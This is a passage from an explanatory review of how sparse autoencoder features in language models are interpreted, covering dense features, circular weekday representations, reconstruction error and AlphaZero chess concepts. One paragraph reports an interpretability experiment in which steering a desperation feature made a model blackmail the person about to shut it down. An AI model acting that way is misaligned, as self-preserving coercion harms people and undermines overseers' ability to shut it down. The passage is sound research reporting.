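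A feature for a fixed topic should not behave like this. If a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge, examples from any text will be about the bridge, so the judge should recognise a continuation that mentions it. But part of the increase occurs because a continuation resembles the text it continues more than it resembles unrelated texts, whatever the features do. This resemblance cannot explain why steering moved continuations towards the intended one of two ideas in the same text, so those switches are better evidence for binding than the increase is. Sun and colleagues also say it is difficult to rule out that these features represent some general property too abstract for people to recognise.

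If the binding account is right, interpretability scores would be misleading for these features, because a correct explanation would still score low. Suppose the judge is told that a feature marks one of the two main ideas in the current text. Given a new passage about a merger and a lawsuit, the judge would have to guess which of the two the feature marks. The explanation would score low because the common tests check whether a description predicts the feature's activity, and this one describes its role.

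### Features that regulate confidence

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It then turns the logits into probabilities. The unembedding maps some directions in the activation to nearly zero, so changing the activation along them has little direct effect on which token comes next. Yet these directions account for a substantial part of the activation's size.

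Sun and colleagues looked for features that read from the ten most neglected directions. In layer 25, 99.6% of features had less than a fifth of their encoder vector in the space spanned by these directions. Three quarters of the remaining features were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense features in the layer. They were hard to interpret from either the tokens that activated them or the tokens they promoted, which were mostly odd vocabulary entries that the model had rarely seen in training.

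These features can still affect the output through RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its overall size (its root mean square) just before the unembedding. Adding something large along a direction the unembedding ignores increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else. The logits then move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

For example, suppose the useful part of an activation has length 1 and gives three tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0, so their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. A feature then adds a component of length √3 along a direction that the unembedding ignores and that is perpendicular to the useful part. The total length becomes √(1 + 3) = 2, so rescaling halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens is unchanged, but the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities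 are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

To see whether Gemma does this, Sun and colleagues removed the information along each feature's direction and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Some of the features had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones. For one feature that stood out, removing the direction it shares with its opposed partner lowered the entropy. This effect was substantially smaller when the researchers held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, as expected if most of it passes through the rescaling. The combined activity of the pair was also strongly correlated with the entropy of the output.

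This case is stronger than the context-binding one because it has a specific mechanism and an experiment that blocks it, but it covers only some of the features in this class. Others had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what they do.

The text alone doesn't show what the pair responds to, because both features track something inside the model. The tokens that activate such a feature most strongly may have nothing in common except that Gemma's next-token predictions were uncertain. An explainer given those predictions alongside each passage might well have found the pattern. The feature is therefore real and has a short explanation, but the standard procedure never gives the explainer the information needed to find it.

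### The dense features nobody has explained

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they found, and most of this work used one model and one type of SAE. They do not claim that the rest are all meaningful. Some may be noisy blends of several sparse features, and researchers do not yet have a good way to tell a blend from a truly dense concept.

An SAE may also mix concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents position in the sentence along one direction and position in the paragraph along another. Both directions are in use on nearly every token, so an SAE can rebuild the activations equally well from two mixtures of them, and the sparsity penalty does little to favour the separate directions. Each feature would then partly track both positions, which would make it hard to describe even though both concepts are simple. Sun and colleagues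 found that features correlated with the distance from the last full stop were usually also correlated with the distance from the last newline. This is only suggestive because, as they note, the two distances are themselves correlated in ordinary text.

A better SAE might fix blends and mixtures. But even a perfect SAE, which recovered exactly the directions a model uses, could produce some features that are hard to interpret. At the last layer, setting the rescaling aside, a feature can only add a fixed set of numbers to the logits, multiplied by its value a. The relative odds of two possible next tokens are therefore

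ln(P₁ / P₂) = c + a·d

where c comes from everything else in the activation and d is the difference between the feature's effects on the two tokens. If everything else stays the same, increasing a can only push these odds in one direction.

In text, the likelihood of a word often does not rise or fall steadily with a feature's value. Suppose a model is completing "The weather was", and a feature's value is the temperature in degrees. As the day gets warmer, "pleasant" should become more likely relative to "unpleasant", then less likely once it is too hot. The temperature feature cannot produce this by itself, but the model could add a second feature that is active only above 20 degrees. If the log odds of "pleasant" over "unpleasant" start at −1 at 0 degrees, the first feature adds 0.1 per degree, and the second subtracts 0.3 for every degree above 20, then the log odds are +1 at 20 degrees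 and −2 at 35.

Together, the two features give sensible predictions. But at 35 degrees, the first promotes "pleasant" more strongly than at lower temperatures, even though the model will almost certainly write "unpleasant". Anyone who studied that feature alone would misunderstand how heat affects the model's prediction. A more complicated relationship would need more features, each correcting the sum of the others, and they would mean less and less individually.

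This theoretical argument shows only that such features are possible. It applies most directly to single-layer models or to the end of larger ones, because later layers can transform a feature's effect in more complicated ways. A model could also compute pleasantness in an earlier layer and give it a separate feature, which would be easy to interpret. How often real models use correction features is an open question. If they do, it would be more natural to explain features in groups than individually.

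### Describing a feature by its weights

If summarising texts fails for these features, researchers can instead look at how a feature connects to the rest of the model. Liu and Deng do this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), using the weights of the SAE and the model without running any text through them. They compare a feature's encoder vector with the vectors that represent incoming tokens to see which tokens would activate it. They also pass its decoder direction through the unembedding to see which next tokens it promotes.

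Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if the tokens it promotes form a coherent group. The ten highest-ranked tokens must be spelled alike and have similar vectors, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma 2 9B that passes promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model pass the next-token test. When they removed features that passed, the logit of the top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other features of similar size that were active on the same token changed it by at most 0.13.

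The share of features that pass depends on where the thresholds are set. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer because there was no natural cut-off. The average share of Gemma features that pass rises from about 10% with strict thresholds to about 50% with loose ones. A feature could also represent a clear subject without promoting a group of similar words, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of features have no meaning.

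The results also depend on whether the test looks at incoming tokens or the next token. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features pass the incoming-token test but almost none pass the next-token test. In the final layers, the pattern is reversed.

Liu and Deng also looked for features that direct attention, which moves information between a transformer's tokens. The model computes a query for each token and compares it with a key for that token and each earlier one. The better the match, the more information the token takes in from that position. A feature can therefore change which positions a token takes information from, or how much later tokens take from it, without being tied to any word. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer and simulated how the features would attend to one another. They called a feature a query specialist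 if, in at least one part of that layer, ten other features received more than 95% of its attention. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features met this standard, but only 10% did in Llama.

Ablation confirmed that these features affect attention. Removing a query specialist changed the token's attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature, depending on the layer and model. For features that attract attention, the ratio was between 9 and 37. These ratios are large partly because removing the comparison features had almost no effect. Removing a feature that attracts attention typically changed the average attention from later tokens by around 0.001, where each token's attention sums to 1.

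This method finds roles that a summary of texts would miss, but it does not describe them. Knowing that a feature steers one part of the next layer does not explain what the feature responds to or why. The simulation also makes each feature compete with all the others in the SAE, although only a small fraction are active on a real token. It covers only the next layer, and it can miss a role that several features share.

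The entropy features would probably fail the token test too. They promote odd, unrelated tokens, and their real effect comes from the size of the whole activation, which a calculation on one feature's direction cannot show.

### Describing a feature by its effects

The alternative is to remove a feature in many different texts and see how the output changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did this for three SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They borrow the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like feature represents a fixed piece of information, such as the fact that a city is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt contains.

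The researchers looked for pointer-like features using four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one, the model reads a random sequence of words, sees the start of the sequence again and has to continue it. In another, it has to apply rules about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin". The researchers kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, and required the same consistency across different versions of the prompt. This left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

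Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing control features with similar activity. On a task of matching groups of words to labels, removing nine selected features from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine controls left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was smallest on the copying task with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. The researchers removed each set all at once, so some features in a set may contribute little.

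They then removed the features one at a time, in up to 64 contexts each, and recorded how every logit changed. If a feature always pushed the output the same way, these changes would point in one direction. There were 239 pointer-like cases, counting a feature once for each task and SAE in which it was selected. In 159 of them, the changes did not fit any of the method's defined patterns. Among the other 80 cases, 74 were diffuse or otherwise unresolved, three followed a single direction and three stayed within a few dimensions.

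We would expect this of a feature that helps with copying. It should help raise the logit for "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit for "car" when the word is "car". The feature does the same job each time but promotes different tokens, so a list of those tokens would describe it no better than a list of topics.

But diffuse effects do not reliably indicate a pointer-like feature. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the features involved in recalling which country a city is in had effects confined to a few dimensions, and single directions were again very rare. Most of the others had no clear pattern either. Hoang and colleagues could call a feature pointer-like because they had designed the task that revealed it. They could not have identified the operation it supports from the shape of its effects alone. For a feature found without such a task, somebody would first have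 to guess what kind of operation to test.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a feature through the later features it influences, an approach that may help explain such features. The researchers compared two transcoder features that were both active on text about green and promoted words for green. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

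The same researchers also examined several features related to desperation, whose activating texts and promoted words looked much the same. Only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing it. The researchers tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Steering with that one feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect.

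To see whether this works more generally, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ordering would average 0.5. The average was 0.457 with only the activating texts, 0.446 with the texts and promoted tokens, 0.381 with the texts and downstream features, and 0.355 with all three. The groups were few and chosen to be confusing, so the results are weak evidence about features in general. In these groups, though, Claude did barely better than chance with the activating texts alone, and it often picked the wrong feature even with all three kinds of information.

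## Concepts that do not fit one direction, and what goes unreconstructed

SAEs are designed around the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept along a single direction and that an activation is the sum of a few of these. Each SAE feature has one direction and one value, which is never negative. This suits a concept that is present to some degree, such as Arabic script. But a day of the week is one of seven options in a repeating order, and a colour varies in both hue and lightness. If a concept needs several dimensions, an SAE has to build it from features that each cover only part of it.

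### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that do not fit one direction. They counted a concept only if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. For example, a location takes two numbers, but it counts as two concepts if latitude and longitude vary independently.

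They expected an SAE to use many similar directions for any such concept, so they sorted the features of each SAE into groups with similar directions. They then plotted the reconstruction from only the features in each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too.

If Monday is day 0 and the circle has a radius of 1, day number a sits at

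(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Neighbouring days are therefore about 51° apart. Going two days forward means turning by about 103° from any starting day, and turning past Sunday leads back to Monday without any special rule.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to a different day's position on the circle. They set the rest of that activation to its average over all the prompts, so that only the circle could indicate the starting day. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At other positions in the circle's plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

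This is strong evidence that these models read the day from the circle, but weaker evidence that they count forward by turning around it. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 prompts right. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites Feucht and colleagues (2026) as showing that a model can represent a repeating concept as a circle without using that circle for the computation.

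### How an SAE divides a circle

Suppose an SAE has one feature for this circle, and its direction points at Monday. The matches for Monday to Sunday are 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. After the SAE sets the negative matches to zero, the feature is most active on Monday and less active on Tuesday and Sunday. Its activation is the same on those two days, so it does not distinguish them.

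Four features, in two opposed pairs along perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every day exactly. If one axis points at Monday, then Monday needs one active feature and every other day needs two, for an average of about 1.9. Seven features, one for each day, also give an exact reconstruction, but the sparsity penalty favours them because each day needs only one active feature.

Engels and colleagues make this argument in general terms. They also trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. When an SAE had ten features, their directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the features were active on each point. The directions had no natural placement.

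An explainer would probably do well on the seven weekday features, because an explanation like "the word Monday" is short and accurate and should predict its feature's activity. But the order of the days is in the angles between the seven directions, so none of the seven explanations would mention it. Unlike a feature that resists explanation, the order is easy to describe, but it has no feature of its own to attach the description to.

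Looking at the SAE features together still reveals the circle. Engels and colleagues repeated their intervention on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using the plane from the group of SAE features. On average, the new day's answer was 2.01 logits ahead of the old one, compared with 2.58 when they fitted the circle to the activations directly. The plane from the SAE also worked when they reused it in layer 6, where the directly fitted circle failed.

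### Seven points or a continuous ring

How much the seven explanations miss depends on whether positions between the days on the circle also represent times. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In a late layer of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was. If the circle represents time continuously, seven features would divide it at arbitrary points.

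Gupta and colleagues tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences that gave a time and a day. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, the hour turned the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by similar amounts to the hour.

They then used prompts where the next word should be an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large shift outside the plane, along the difference between late and early, made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not on this circle.

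The space between days also seems unstable. When the researchers moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The change was smoother when they moved it in layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had reported smooth changes from steering around the circle, but Gupta and colleagues point out that they steered close to the output, where later layers can do little to alter the result.

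Another possibility was that the gaps represent uncertainty between two days. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. It was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely than when the day was certain. This suggests that a Monday feature could be weakly active when the model represents Monday as only a possibility. Explaining the feature as "the word Monday" would miss that meaning. Such uncertainty may be one reason why weak activity in a feature sometimes means something different from strong activity.

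These results favour seven separate states over a continuous ring. If that is right, one feature per day describes the states well and leaves out only their arrangement. But Engels and colleagues found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, which Gupta and colleagues would not have seen in their sample of web text because they selected passages ending in the name of a day. They also caution that researchers do not fully understand why activations are more sensitive in some places than others. Weekdays have only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as colour may well behave differently.

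### Curved concepts in general

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied quantities that vary continuously. They use "manifold" loosely to mean a curved structure with few dimensions inside a space with many. They put different ages, temperatures and colours into template sentences and plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Similar values produced nearby activations, usually along a curve. The activations for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

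An SAE has no natural place to cut a continuous curve. Suppose hue is a point on a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE with k = 1 has n directions spaced evenly around the circle. A hue at an angle φ from the nearest direction gets the value cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. If all hues are equally common, the average squared error is

½ − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

The SAE's reconstruction error on the circle is 6.4% of the activation's squared length with seven features, 0.8% with 20 and 0.03% with 100. The SAE can keep reducing this error by cutting the circle into smaller pieces. A feature might then mean "blue" in one SAE and "slightly greenish blue" in another, although the model is the same. Neither explanation would be wrong, but they would differ because the SAEs are different sizes.

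Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. An SAE can instead capture the whole structure, using the same small group of features for every value. They prove that an idealised SAE does this for a structure that occupies k dimensions if the reconstruction is good enough, exactly k of the SAE's features span those dimensions, and no two of its directions have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is one third. Neighbouring directions in the weekday example have a similarity of 0.62, so the guarantee does not apply to an SAE with one feature for each day.

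Sparsity affects which of these happens. Bhalla and colleagues varied the number of active features in a test on artificial activations that contained known shapes. The SAE captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces spread across unrelated groups of features, and with many more, redundant features overlapped and lost their specific roles. They call this last outcome dilution and report that real SAEs tend towards it, with some features covering one stretch of a curve and others covering most of it.

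This would make individual features hard to explain. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a feature which is one part of a curved structure may have no meaning on its own, and that an explainer may invent one. It would also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. These are plausible interpretations of earlier results, but they do not show how many of the features with low interpretability scores are pieces of a curve.

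The obvious remedy is to find the groups and explain each one as a whole. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a model from physics to find features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered the original shapes without labels. They consider it less reliable for real SAEs, where many features respond to several things, but still the best option for now.

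It is unclear how common curved concepts are. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups of features in Mistral and found nothing as clear as the days and months. They could not tell whether few such structures exist or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues describe curved structures as ubiquitous, but they found their examples by choosing quantities that vary continuously and writing sentences to elicit them. Concepts chosen this way are more likely to be curved than typical ones.

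Different types of SAE may also suit different shapes, so one type might find a concept that another misses. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) credits Hindupur and colleagues (2025) with showing that each type relies on its own assumptions about the data, so its encoder needs to match the structure that researchers hope to find. For instance, a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active features, which is awkward if one token involves a three-dimensional concept and the next involves only a one-dimensional concept. The paper also mentions later designs for particular kinds of structure, including one by Lubana and colleagues for patterns that unfold over time.

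### Whether everything decomposes into features

Some researchers doubt that everything a model does can be broken into parts that have names, as hues and weekdays do. They argue against what is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If this is true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. There is good evidence for a weaker hypothesis, that some concepts have their own directions, but that evidence does not establish the stronger one.

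A quantity can have a clear role in a calculation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. When someone adds 47 and 38 on paper, they carry a 1 that doesn't appear in either number or in the answer, 85. If a language model has a direction for an intermediate result like this, the texts that activate it may have nothing visible in common. The feature would make sense only to someone who already understood the calculation.

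A deeper objection is that some knowledge, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit, may have no representation of its own. Fluent English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but most have never thought about the rule, and their brains need not store it explicitly. A language model could follow the same rule through the combined effect of thousands of weights. An SAE might find features for size words and colour words, but there would be no feature for the rule.

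The best reply is that these objections confuse explaining a model's weights with explaining its activations. Tacit knowledge is in the weights, whereas an SAE describes the activations. If a later layer uses a result that an early layer computed, that result has to be in the activations between them. A list of features can therefore include everything that one layer passes to the next without including the rule about adjectives. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its feature values must preserve the activations' geometric structure, even if that structure is hard to see in any one feature.

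This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a list of features would describe the whole model. It gives a reason to think that a good SAE will keep the results passed between layers, but it does not show that every such result has a short description. Whether an SAE keeps these results depends on how well it reconstructs the activations, and no SAE does so perfectly.

### Linear and nonlinear error

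Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs have less reconstruction error, but that the error seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, which they call dark matter. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation x, and used it to divide the error into two parts:

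linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

A missing concept often produces linear error. If the model stores a concept along a direction perpendicular to all the SAE's features, the SAE always drops that part of the activation, and a fixed matrix can extract the dropped part. A threshold produces mostly nonlinear error. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.6, and the concept it represents has a true value of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The SAE outputs 0 in place of 1 and reproduces the other values, so the errors are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The best straight line through these four points explains only 7% of the variation in the error.

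For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Engels and colleagues report that the activation linearly predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. The figures varied by SAE, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. Large and small SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens.

The SAE reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this does not fully explain the linear error. If B only had to restore the missing length, the linear error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

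In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle, wider SAEs with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. In some earlier and later layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. Allowing more features to be active reduced the nonlinear error too. The nonlinear error therefore depends partly on the SAE, but adding features without relaxing sparsity may not remove it.

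### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error to find out whether the nonlinear error contains concepts that the original SAE missed. Both errors came from a single SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and they were about the same size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, averaged over 1,000 features from each SAE. Both differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer concepts, but they are small.

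The researchers also tested whether the missing part of the activation affects the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting the next token. Adding back either part of the error reduced this damage, roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore contains something that affects the model's predictions.

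That does not mean the missing part consists of concepts. Engels and colleagues suggest three possible sources of error:

- concepts that the SAE has not learned
- dense content in the activation, which no small set of directions could represent
- distortion that the SAE introduces when it approximates concepts it has learned

To test whether dense content or distortion ends up in the nonlinear error, they replaced real activations with an SAE's own reconstructions, in which they knew every direction. They then added random noise to the input, to imitate dense content, or to the output, to imitate distortion. The amount of nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise, so they suspect that nonlinear error is mostly distortion.

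If the researchers are right, adding back the nonlinear error helps by repairing concepts the SAE already has rather than by supplying new ones. It would then make sense that features trained on this error are harder to explain, because the difference between a concept's true value and the SAE's approximation may not have a topic. But the test depends on the quality of its artificial activations, and when the researchers built these from random directions instead, their method for separating the sources did not work as expected.

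Curved concepts could also contribute to the nonlinear error that stays constant as SAEs get wider. In the example with seven features for hue, the error swings back and forth as the hue goes around the circle. The best matrix would predict only about 6% of this error, so almost all of it is nonlinear, even though the concept has an obvious name. Curved concepts probably aren't the main source of the constant error, because cutting the circle into smaller pieces should reduce their error, but they could still account for part of it if wider SAEs use their additional features for other things.

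Engels and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. They first replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for good feature values for each activation separately. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder does not seem to be the main cause. They also tried to predict the nonlinear error from SAEs on the components that feed into the layer. This accounted for 4% to 14% of it.

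The linear error is a more promising place to look for missing concepts. It shrinks as SAEs get wider, as we would expect if the additional features represent concepts that smaller SAEs missed. But it probably contains dense content too, and the new SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on it explained at most half of its variance.

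## Concepts for which people have no word

The order of the weekdays has no SAE feature of its own, but it is easy to describe because people have words for the days. A model could also represent something that people have never had a reason to name. An explainer would then have to use the nearest existing word, and this might look like a good explanation.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

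Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is the usual situation. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. They expect that even the concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on closer inspection.

Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. Its activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, so "sentiment" was a reasonable label. But Hewitt and colleagues think the label encourages confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find familiar, high-level concepts, and once they have given something a familiar name, they have less reason to look for differences. A new label such as "sentiment-M" would remind them that the machine's concept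 probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

A feature can have a high interpretability score and still differ from the human concept used to explain it. Suppose a feature matches human judgments of sentiment on every passage except the sarcastic ones, which make up 5% of the test. The explanation "positive sentiment" would be right 95% of the time, and few people would investigate further. Anyone who used the feature to study sarcastic reviews would be wrong about all of them.

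In this example, though, existing words are enough to correct the explanation, since "positive sentiment, taking sarcasm literally" describes the feature exactly. A machine's concept can therefore differ from the human one without being hard to describe, so the argument for new words depends on cases where existing words can't correct the explanation.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines have different concepts. Their best-known illustration is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because of some general pattern that people still don't recognise. One move is weak evidence of such a pattern, because a program can also find surprising moves by calculating more continuations than a person could.

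### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts of this kind more systematically. AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength in chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

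For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and rejected alternatives. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations that scores higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones at every step. If AlphaZero selects a line because it gains control of the centre, for example, a direction for control of the centre should score higher throughout that line. The researchers favoured directions that involve few neurons. They also allowed for lines that are good because they avoid something.

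Most directions found this way would probably represent familiar ideas, so the researchers took steps to find new ones. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers in which AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by those from human games, although the positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied.

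They then applied two filters, the first for teachability. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrate it and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

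The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original ones.

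### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

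| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the gains and losses vary enough to imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would probably still not be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

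It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The study compared the student networks with a group trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

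The attempt to describe one of the concepts in words is just as informative. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to sacrifice a pawn next to its own king.

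Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description could fit a lot of good chess. They acknowledge that it may not capture the whole concept, and that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept with named ones and found that it was related to gaining space and recapturing material. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

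If that gain is real, the grandmaster partly learned, from examples, a concept that the researchers could describe only vaguely. The grandmaster had to use the concept to find a move, which goes further than intruder detection, where people only have to recognise that a text does not belong.

The study provides little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could not understand. Its teachability filter removed concepts that a student neural network could not learn from examples, and these may have included the ones people would find hardest. The 97.6% that failed are not all hard to understand, though, because many of the original directions represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position.

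### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

Puzzles are a convenient way to teach chess, but they are less suited to teaching most of what a language model represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people want to discuss and for human concepts that people want machines to follow.

A successful word has to be general enough for people to use it often, but specific enough to be informative. There is no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one person's table, because nobody else would need it. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to be a useful explanation, while the statement that AlphaZero will sometimes give up material is too vague to predict much.

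Their method adds one token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer. The researchers put the new token into prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. They train the embedding to make the first response more likely than the second. Because nothing else in the model changes, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt does not contain the new token.

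In one of their first experiments, the researchers tried to capture a concept of the model's own. Google's Gemma wrote several responses to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a response that was "extremely" this word. It refused to give a recipe for tiramisu when asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, apparently because Gemma tends to give refusals low scores. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured some of the difference between high- and low-scoring responses, but the effect was modest.

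Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma 3 4B. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each word reproduced:

share of gap closed = (result with the new word − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

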